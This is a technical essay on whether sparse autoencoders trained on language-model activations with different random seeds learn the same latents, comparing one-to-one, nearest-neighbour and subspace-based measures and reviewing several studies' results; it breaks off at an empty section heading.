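# Comparing sparse autoencoders across random seeds by subspaces and groups of latents

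## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and how two dictionaries are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, picked from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, to find out what information a model represents as it processes text. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.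 This works only if few features are active at once. If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, then searching for the set that rebuilds each vector from as few directions as possible might recover the features.

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Two SAEs that differ only in the seed often learn different directions, although they should find the same ones if those directions are really there. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a counterpart in the second run for only 30 percent of the learned units in the largest model they tried. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Other researchers suspect that comparing SAEs unit by unit is too strict, and that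 two SAEs with few units in common may still share coarser structure.

A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, and an SAE's dictionary is the full set of directions its latents can add. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes a latent from a feature, which is a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. The distinction matters because people disagree about whether latents are features.

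### What an SAE computes

Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard design, which one can write latent by latent as

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - c) + t_i\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, a_i$$

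The top line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset $c$ from $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with $e_i$, the latent's row in the encoder's weight matrix. This measures how strongly the latent's pattern is present. The encoder then adds a second offset $t_i$, and the maximum sets negative values to zero, a step known as ReLU. The $n$ results make up the code $z$, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The bottom line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction $a_i$ (a column in the decoder's weight matrix) by the matching entry of $z$, sums the products and adds $c$ back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

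Training pushes down the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. On its own that isn't enough. With more latents than dimensions, a network could copy its input perfectly by using all its latents at once, and almost any set of directions would do for that. So the SAE needs a reason to use few. Ideally one would count the non-zero entries in the code and minimise the count, but as Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, explain, that problem is NP-hard even for one signal and a known dictionary. The usual stand-in is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code:

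$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the code entries. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding every direction at a fixed length, and most later designs do the same.

TopK is the other common rule. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues list several advantages over the L1 penalty, including that the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning a penalty, and that TopK does not shrink the remaining activations towards zero.

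### Why the same data allow many dictionaries

Put many activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and ignore the offsets. An SAE then looks for a dictionary $A$ and a matrix of codes $F$ with $X \approx AF$. The trouble is that for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$AF = (AM)(M^{-1}F)$$

Mixing the directions with any invertible linear map and applying the inverse map to the codes leaves the reconstruction unchanged. When there are more directions than dimensions, there is even more freedom, because many different codes can produce the same vector even with a fixed dictionary.

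Sparsity is supposed to remove this freedom. Suppose the data are the points (2, 0) and (0, 3) in the plane. A dictionary with one direction along each axis needs one non-zero entry per point, with L1 norms of 2 and 3. If both directions are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the dictionary still reproduces both points, but each point needs two non-zero entries and the L1 norms rise to about 2.8 and 4.2. The second point also needs a negative entry, which ReLU forbids. Sparsity therefore favours the original dictionary. But if the data are instead a round cloud that fills the plane evenly in all directions, the rotated dictionary does as well on average as the original, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer either one.

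When sparsity is enough to determine the factorisation, the remaining freedom is harmless. One can list the same directions in another order, or stretch a direction and shrink its codes to compensate. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls a factorisation "essentially unique" if it has no other freedom than these two. Fixing the length of the directions rules out stretching, but Gribonval and Schnass point out that a direction and its codes can still both change sign. In an SAE with ReLU, the codes can't be negative, so the sign is fixed too and only the order can vary.

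It is less clear whether real SAEs are in this position. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that implies they could be. The theorem concerns two dictionaries that both reproduce the data exactly from codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries, for some fixed $k$. If two different codes of that kind never give the same vector within either dictionary (the "spark condition"), and the data are varied enough, then the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale, even if they have more directions than the data have dimensions.

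The requirement that the codes be "varied enough" is demanding. The theorem relies on a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes. That is 940,800 codes for the toy problem on which Song and colleagues try the idea, with 16 directions and 3 active at a time. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. This many codes is sufficient, but far fewer may be needed, since the toy SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000 data points. Still, no language-model experiment comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, and real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, which the theorem doesn't allow for. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, claims the opposite without qualification, that infinitely many dictionaries reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. This is false under the theorem's conditions,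 but real SAEs don't meet those conditions, so the theorem can't settle whether the claim is true of them.

Seeds could also disagree even if one dictionary were the best, because the training loss has many local minima, where a descent algorithm can stop without having found the lowest one. Gribonval and Schnass note this for L1 dictionary learning in general, and Paulo and Belrose attribute their result to it. So a mismatch between two runs could mean that several dictionaries are equally good, or that one or both runs stopped short of the best, and we can't tell which from the dictionaries alone.

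### Matching the latents

The order of latents carries no meaning, so latent 17 in one run need not correspond to latent 17 in another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this by reordering the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way. The shuffled copy computes the same function with the same latents, though its weight matrices look very different. Any fair measure of similarity must give the original and the shuffled copy a perfect score, so it must match latents between the two SAEs before measuring how similar they are.

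The raw material is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. With decoder directions $a_i$ in dictionary A and $b_j$ in dictionary B, one computes it for every pair and gets a table. Here is an invented one for two dictionaries with four latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
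| **A1** | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **A2** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **A4** | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

One-to-one matching gives every latent in A a different partner in B, and among all such pairings takes the one with the highest total. Song and colleagues use the average over the matched pairs as their consistency score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i}|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})|$$

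where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of pairing up the latents, and the absolute value makes the score blind to sign. In the table the best pairing is the diagonal, with a total of 2.98 and an average of 0.745. A2 would rather have B1, but A1 has it, and to swap them would cost more than it gains. A4 is marginally closer to B2 than to B4, and gives way for the same reason.

With four latents, one can check all 24 pairings by hand. For real dictionaries, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and Belrose, reports in a blog post that comparing two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

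Nearest-neighbour matching drops the rule that partners must differ. Each latent in A simply takes its most similar latent in B. In the table A1 and A2 both take B1, A3 takes B3 and A4 takes B2, and the average goes up to 0.825. This average is the mean best cosine, or "mean max cosine similarity":

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(a_i, b_j)$$

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, used this measure to check whether an SAE had recovered the known directions behind artificial data. The measure takes little compute and works when the dictionaries have different sizes, but the result depends on which dictionary one starts from. Starting from B, the best cosines in the table are 0.92, 0.68, 0.90 and 0.66, and the average is 0.79.

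The choice of matching rule matters less on real SAEs than the table suggests, and it hardly changes how many latents count as recurring. Paulo and Belrose found the same cosine under both rules for the vast majority of latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use nearest neighbours because they compare 96 runs and want a value for each latent. When they repeated the matching with the one-to-one rule, the latents that both rules matched made up 97.8 percent of those that at least one rule matched. The choice may still matter for the few latents like A2, whose nearest neighbour already has a partner, because they are the most likely sign that one run has two latents where the other has one.

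### The 0.7 line

An average doesn't show how many latents have a close partner, so most studies also count the matched latents, those whose cosine with their partner reaches a threshold, nearly always 0.7. In the table, three out of four latents are matched under nearest-neighbour matching from A's side, and two under one-to-one matching.

The cosine threshold of 0.7 comes from one pair of SAEs trained on a small model called Pythia-160M. Latents can be matched one-to-one by their decoder directions or by their encoder directions, and EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excluded over 99 percent of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed. Paulo and Belrose therefore count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any latent in the other SAE. *Stable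 and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both counts and the mean best cosine, which is sensible because all three measures get described as the overlap between seeds.

A threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which roughly half of a direction's squared length is perpendicular to its partner. The threshold can also be too strict. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives one example of a latent whose counterparts in two other seeds have cosines of 0.65 and 0.79, so only one passes, although the texts that activate the latent most strongly show the same pattern in all three runs. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several kinds of SAE and found that the share of recurring latents fell as the threshold rose, but the ranking of the kinds stayed the same. So 0.7 seems safe for comparing SAE designs, but much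 less safe for estimating what fraction of latents is "real".

### What a missing partner means

A4's best cosine is 0.68, so it has no partner at the 0.7 threshold under either matching. But if B2 and B4 are perpendicular to each other, their sum has a cosine of 0.95 with A4. In that case dictionary B does have the direction, divided between two latents. If A4's cosine with every latent in B had been 0.1, no small combination would have come close, and it would be fair to call the direction missing. A count of matched latents doesn't distinguish these two cases. Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether, when a latent fails to reappear, its direction is absent from the new dictionary or the SAE has learned different axes for the same region of the space.

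A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can normally build any vector using enough latents, so "B can rebuild A4" is informative only when few latents may take part, or when there is an independent reason to pick them. One might also compare the texts on which latents fire, since two latents could point the same way but fire on different texts, or point different ways but fire on the same texts.

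Researchers have given four answers to the question of what should recur across seeds. Song and colleagues hold that each latent should recur individually, and that a dictionary with many unmatched latents is a poor one that better training can improve on. Gerasimov and colleagues hold that SAEs learn the same subspace (all the vectors that a given set of directions can be combined to make) with every seed, and that many of the unmatched latents are arbitrary axes of it. A third view, which draws on comparisons of small and large SAEs such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), is that one latent in a run corresponds to several narrower ones in another. The fourth is that some concepts, like the days of the week, may need more than one direction, so the whole group of latents that represents such a concept should recur.

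## The view that each latent should recur on its own

People who work with SAEs mostly use latents one at a time. They name a latent after reading the texts on which it fires, or steer the model's output towards a topic by adding the latent's decoder direction to the activations. They also use latents as nodes in a circuit, a diagram of how the parts of a computation feed into one another. If a second run of the same SAE has no such latent, the name, the steering effect and the node may reflect one training run rather than the model. For this reason, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of *Position*, that latents should be individually reproducible. They think this matters most for SAEs that many projects share, because a quirk of one run can then affect all of their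 results.

Paulo and Belrose eventually rejected the view, but they describe the hope behind it. An SAE might list every feature of a model, and someone could then check the list to make sure the model never lies. A complete list is only possible if there is one correct way to divide the activations into features.

Song and colleagues call two dictionaries strongly consistent if their directions can be paired one-to-one so that the two in each pair are multiples of each other. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average absolute cosine between directions matched one-to-one. It equals 1 exactly when the dictionaries are strongly consistent.

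### What the theorems require

Expecting each latent to recur on its own is reasonable only if sparse dictionaries can be unique. The uniqueness theorem from the first section, which Song and colleagues adapt from Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, shows that they can be if reconstruction is exact, the codes are sparse and varied, and the spark condition holds.

A TopK SAE has the right sparsity by construction, and its reconstruction error can be measured. The spark condition is harder to check, since a direct check would require testing every set of $2k$ directions. Song and colleagues use a "round trip" test instead. They decode a sparse code $f$ into a vector, feed the vector to the encoder, and check whether it returns $f$. If this works for every code, the spark condition must hold, because the encoder gives only one output per vector, so no two codes can decode to the same vector.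 In practice, one can test only a sample of codes. The condition on the variety of the codes can't be checked at all, since it concerns the unknown process that produced the activations. Song and colleagues therefore treat a high score on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency and not as proof that the theorem applies.

The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, remove this restriction. They suppose that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ "atoms", which are directions of length one with non-negative weights. They also need a spark condition with a margin: for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries must satisfy

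$$\|Av\|_2 \ge \gamma \|v\|_2$$

Finally, every set of $K$ atoms must occur together, in proportions varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting codes. Any other dictionary that meets the same margin condition and reproduces the activations exactly must then be larger or less sparse, so at their size and sparsity the atoms are unique up to order. No such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ directions at a time, and one with fewer than $M$ directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them.

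That is a strong result from assumptions that no real corpus meets, since no corpus contains every combination of $K$ concepts. Real SAEs are also inexact, and probably much smaller than $M$. A second theorem by Peng and colleagues deals with this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ directions then contains a close match for every atom with

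$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary need not be the best one, as long as its loss is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. But it must allow $K$ active latents, the atoms' weights must spread over their whole range, and no atom may almost always be accompanied by some other atom.

I find this theorem the most useful one for thinking about seeds because it allows for imperfect training. Two runs that both reach a fairly low loss must share the common atoms but may differ on the rare ones. The theorem also affects how to interpret a drop in agreement as SAEs get wider. If the frequency of the atom with rank $i$ falls off as $i^{-2}$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary width $m$. A dictionary four times as wide then has twice as many guaranteed atoms, but they make up half as large a share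 of the dictionary. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so these rates are lower bounds rather than predictions.

The condition about accompanying atoms excludes an ordinary case. A feature for dogs presumably never occurs without a feature for animals, if the model has both. Take a parent direction $a_p$ and a child direction $a_c$ whose feature is active only when the parent is. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

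$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Both sides use the same number of directions, and both features fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction has changed. If the two original directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the child's old and new directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which drops below 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.02. So two seeds could each have a latent for dogs that fires on the same texts, and a comparison of decoder directions would count each latent as missing from the other seed. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for such families, but it guarantees only that the dictionary recovers when each feature fires. One-to-one matching of directions can therefore undercount what two runs have in common, even if atoms exist.

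### What Paulo and Belrose found

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Two seeds shared 42 percent of their latents under a deliberately strict rule that both the encoder and decoder matchings had to satisfy.

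The cosines fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. The average cosine was 0.72 when the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. This supports using a threshold, because relatively few latents lie near it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35 percent of latents had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of finding a partner in each new run, only about 1 percent would still be unmatched after eight tries. So latents differ a great deal in how reproducible they are, and a single overlap figure averages over some that nearly always recur and others that hardly ever do. The unmatched share fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that goes to zero, so some latents would probably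 still have no partner even with more seeds of the same kind.

The 30 percent figure for Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents. This figure and the two Pythia figures are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026.

On Pythia, the overlap fell when the SAE had more latents and when more of them could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was similar across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of latents were shared, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

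Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The share of latents that recur does fall with scale, but the number that recur may still grow, because doubling the width increases that number unless the share falls by at least half. The comparison between Pythia and Llama is also weak evidence about the effect of width, since the model changes too.

### Latents with a meaning but no partner

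The unmatched latents would matter less if they were all noise. To test this, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text on which the latent fired. The model then had to use the explanation to distinguish 100 texts on which the latent fired from 100 on which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over all latents was 0.72, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

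Latents that recurred in more seeds had better explanations on average, but many latents that appeared in only one SAE also scored highly. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, mostly in other languages. This example is extreme because Paulo and Belrose chose their low-cosine pairs to have the best explanation on one side and the worst on the other. Gerasimov and colleagues warn that automatic methods can produce plausible explanations even for SAEs trained on models with random weights. So a good explanation doesn't prove that a latent is a unit of the model, although it makes the latent hard to dismiss as a training failure.

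If the latent for country names is real, then the other run lacks a real feature because its dictionary is too small or badly trained. Someone who thinks that latents are the model's units can accept this and keep that view, since a run with room for only some of the rare atoms has to leave others out. Paulo and Belrose also say that a single run probably misses many interpretable features. Their result does rule out treating one SAE as the complete list of features, and they go further when they call the dictionary only a useful way of dividing up the space.

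How often a latent fires should help decide between these readings, because the theorem of Peng and colleagues predicts agreement on common atoms. Frequency only partly explains which latents recurred in Paulo and Belrose's runs. The latents that fired most often had partners in all eight other runs, and the ones that fired least often had none. But a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often, on average, than the latents with partners in every run.

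### A score that can be checked against the truth

Song and colleagues agree that many SAEs are inconsistent but blame how people choose and train them. They first test PW-MCC on artificial data, where they know the true directions and can match a learned dictionary against them directly.

The simplest test is the toy problem from the first section, which has 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and an SAE with 16 latents. TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both kinds, agreement between seeds rose and fell as agreement with the true directions did. This gives the score some support, but unrelated directions often have sizeable cosines in 8 dimensions, so these values aren't comparable to those for language models.

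Agreement between seeds tracked recovery of the true directions less closely when the number of latents differed from the number of true directions. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true directions but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can be about equally good copies of one true direction, and that each run ends up with different copies. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, which uses only the best 80 latents for the comparison with the true directions but averages over all 160 for the comparison between seeds. So a low score between seeds doesn't show that the true directions are missing. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

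They also made some groups of directions much more common than others. The SAEs used more than a proportional share of their latents for the common groups and recovered the rare groups poorly. In a larger version with 400,000 true directions and 1,000 latents, latents that fired more often were also more similar across seeds. This is broadly what one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theorem.

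Song and colleagues suggest using consistency to choose $k$, because reconstruction always improves as $k$ grows and so can't identify a best value. In their test, the true number of active directions was 8, and recovery was best when the SAE also used 8. Recovery fell faster below 8 than above it, so they advise choosing $k$ slightly too high if in doubt. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't support this advice in this case, though the advice may well be good. The spark condition would require any 16 directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible because the test data had only 8 dimensions.

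### Results on language models

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE for Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, on 500 million tokens. They repeated this on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents. The table gives the average PW-MCC between seeds.

| Kind of SAE | How it limits the active latents | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the $k$ largest for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
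| BatchTopK | keeps $k$ per token on average over a batch | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK with nested dictionaries of increasing size | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | starts with an L1 penalty and moves towards counting active latents | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | learns a firing threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
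| Standard | ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are close to best-case values, because for each kind of SAE on Pythia, Song and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the highest consistency. For TopK this was $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that fewer active latents means more overlap.

Latents that fired often again agreed better across seeds. Among TopK latents on Pythia, the average cosine was 0.51 for pairs that fired at most about once or twice per million tokens, and 0.96 for the 33 pairs that fired most often. The overall score can therefore be good even when rare latents change with every seed. Anyone looking for a rare behaviour in a model would need to check the rare latents separately.

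Song and colleagues also tested whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings. They had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each latent in a matched pair, then rate how alike the two explanations were from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with cosines around 0.1 to 8.3 for pairs above 0.58, with 20 pairs in each group. So pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to have more similar meanings, at least as GPT-4.1 described them. There were exceptions, such as a pair whose latents both fired on the word "yellow" and whose explanations were rated 9, although their cosine was below 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 would count both latents as missing from the other run.

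Song and colleagues conclude that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity, especially when they propose a new kind of SAE or publish one for others to use. They say two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. For a one-off study, they allow that longer training may be a better use of the computing budget, in which case researchers should mention the missing score as a limitation. They also caution that consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since two runs can agree on a latent whose explanation is wrong.

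### Why the two studies disagree

An average cosine of 0.82 looks much better than a 42 percent overlap partly because the first is an average and the second is a count. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total being averaged but isn't counted as a match. We can roughly convert each result into the other's terms.

In Paulo and Belrose's study, at least 42 percent of latents had the same partner in both matchings, because the rule for counting a latent as shared requires it. These latents had an average cosine of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. The average over the whole dictionary must therefore be between 0.49 and 0.72, well below 0.82.

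Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of about 16,400 matched pairs had cosines above 0.58. Given the average cosine of 0.82, between 54 and 83 percent of the pairs must have had a cosine of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of the same width on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs at that threshold. These figures are based on decoder directions only, so Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule would lower them by an unknown amount. But the two Pythia SAEs do differ, at least in average cosine.

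Width is a plausible reason for the gap, since Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia as Paulo and Belrose did. Song and colleagues' Gemma SAE is wider than both of those SAEs and still scored 0.79, but it has only 28 latents per dimension of the activations, against about 43 in Paulo and Belrose's SAE. Song and colleagues also chose their settings for consistency and trained on a different part of the model, the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to). The amount of training data can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as much and both studies found that agreement grows with training.

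The kind of SAE doesn't explain it either, because both main results come from TopK. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than L1 training on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found it the most stable kind on Pythia and Gemma. Dead latents, which never fire, may partly explain this disagreement. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of them on Pythia, which lowered their average stability even though dead latents play no part in reconstruction. The models, layers and penalties also differ, and neither study varies them one at a time, so I don't think anyone can yet say which kind is more consistent in general.

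### Loosening and tightening the rule

Letting latents share a partner reveals almost no agreement that one-to-one matching had hidden. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same shared fraction either way. Any latent that passes the threshold with its one-to-one partner also passes it with its nearest neighbour, so sharing can only add matches. Given the 97.8 percent overlap that Gerasimov and colleagues found, it adds only about 2 percent of the matched latents, or fewer than 2 in every 100 latents in the dictionary.

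Nearest-neighbour matching lets latents share a partner but still compares one latent with one latent, so it isn't surprising that it helps so little. Suppose a direction in one run is the sum of $n$ perpendicular directions of equal length in the other. Its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With three or more, none of them reaches a cosine of 0.7, whether or not latents may share a partner.

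Peng and colleagues also try a stricter rule, which they call exclusive matching. They link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity is at least 0.7, then keep a link only if neither latent has any other. In the invented table from the first section, A1 and A2 are both linked to B1, and A3 is linked to B3. Ordinary one-to-one matching can keep two of these links, one for B1 and one for B3. Exclusive matching keeps only the link between A3 and B3, because B1 has two possible partners. Since it discards the cases in which one run seems to have two latents where the other has one, it is a poor measure of how much two dictionaries share, though it works well for finding latents with an unambiguous counterpart.

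Their experiments use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the comparisons change the training data or the width, not just the seed. Between SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched under the largest possible one-to-one matching. Exclusive matching gave 25 to 57 percent, so very few of the matched latents had a second candidate. For comparison, at most 15 percent of principal components matched. These are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and they depend much more on the data.

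Peng and colleagues also followed latents from small SAEs into larger ones. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five wider SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents, and common latents were more likely to persist. This is some of the best evidence that individual latents can be real units, because they persisted through much larger changes than a new seed. But the evidence concerns the common latents of a small dictionary and comes from vectors for whole texts, so it may not carry over to the token-by-token activations in which Paulo and Belrose found many latents without partners.

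The set of matched latents thus stays nearly the same whether latents may share a partner, must each have a different one, or must have only one candidate. If the unmatched latents have anything in common across runs, it must be in how several latents combine or in the texts on which they fire.

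## The view that latents are arbitrary axes of a shared subspace

Suppose an SAE trained with one seed has three latents whose decoder directions lie in the same plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE trained with another seed has three latents in that plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent in the first SAE is 60 degrees from two latents in the second and opposite the third. Its highest cosine similarity is therefore 0.5, so no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold.

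Both runs can still represent every point in the plane. Any vector there lies between two of a run's three directions, so those two can produce it with non-negative codes. To rebuild the point (1, 0), the first run uses only its latent at 0 degrees, with a code of 1. The second run uses its latents at 60 and 300 degrees with a code of 1 each, and their vertical parts cancel. For a point at 60 degrees, the second run needs one latent and the first needs two. If the data fill the plane evenly, like the round cloud in the first section, nothing in training favors either run's directions.

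The sign of the cosine matters here. Each direction in the second run is the opposite of one in the first, so Song and colleagues' score, which uses absolute cosines, would be 1, the maximum. But codes can't be negative, so a latent at 180 degrees can't replace one at 0 degrees.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unmatched latents in real SAEs are likewise arbitrary axes of a subspace that every run has learned.

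### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to the pairs already found, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet along a line have a first principal angle of zero, because they share the line, and a second equal to the angle between the planes.

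In practice, no search is necessary. Let $Q_A$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the first subspace, and let $Q_B$ be the same for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the product of the two:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

For the example, take the horizontal and vertical axes as the basis for the first run's plane. For the second run's plane, take the direction at 60 degrees and the one perpendicular to it. Then

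$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -\sqrt{3}/2 \\ \sqrt{3}/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is a rotation by 60 degrees. Rotations don't change lengths, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. The top left entry is the cosine similarity of 0.5 from the latent-by-latent comparison. It doesn't affect the principal angles, because the singular values are the same for any choice of orthonormal basis.

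Principal angles depend only on the subspaces, and they treat all dimensions alike. Subspace overlap also takes into account where the latents point. It is the share of their squared length that lies inside the other subspace:

$$\frac{\sum_i \|P_B\, a_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|a_i\|^2}, \qquad P_B = Q_B Q_B^\top$$

The matrix $P_B$ projects a vector onto the second subspace. In the example, the projection changes nothing, so the overlap is 1. If the second plane is tilted by 60 degrees around the line at 0 degrees, the first run's latent at 0 degrees still lies in both planes, but its other two latents each keep only 7/16 of their squared length after projection. The overlap falls to 0.625.

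Overlap can depend on which run is the starting point. If the first run has a single latent and the second has three spread evenly over a plane that contains it, the overlap is 1 starting from the first run and 0.5 starting from the second.

### Choosing which latents to compare

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment uses GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Such a dictionary normally spans the whole space, and so does a dictionary of random directions. Even 768 latents picked at random from a dictionary would usually span it. When two dictionaries both span the space, their overlap is 1 and every principal angle is zero, whatever the SAEs have learned. A useful comparison therefore requires selecting a subset of latents first, and the selection largely determines what the result can mean.

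One natural choice is the set of latents that fire together on an input. We can expect the spans of these sets to agree across runs. Suppose $k$ linearly independent activation vectors all use the same $k$ latents in one run and the same $k$ latents in another, and both runs reconstruct them exactly. Each group of latents spans at most $k$ dimensions, and its span contains all $k$ vectors, so both groups span exactly the subspace of those vectors, even if no latent in one resembles any latent in the other.

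*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to SAEs with small reconstruction errors. Its lemma shows that if the subspaces for different groups of latents are well separated and the codes are varied enough, two accurate SAEs must approximate the same region of the data with similar subspaces. The lemma also requires many inputs with exactly the same active latents, which are presumably rare when an SAE activates 64 of its 16,384 latents for every token. It gives a reason why subspaces might recur when latents don't, but it doesn't guarantee that they will in the SAEs people train.

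### Blocks that can't be divided further

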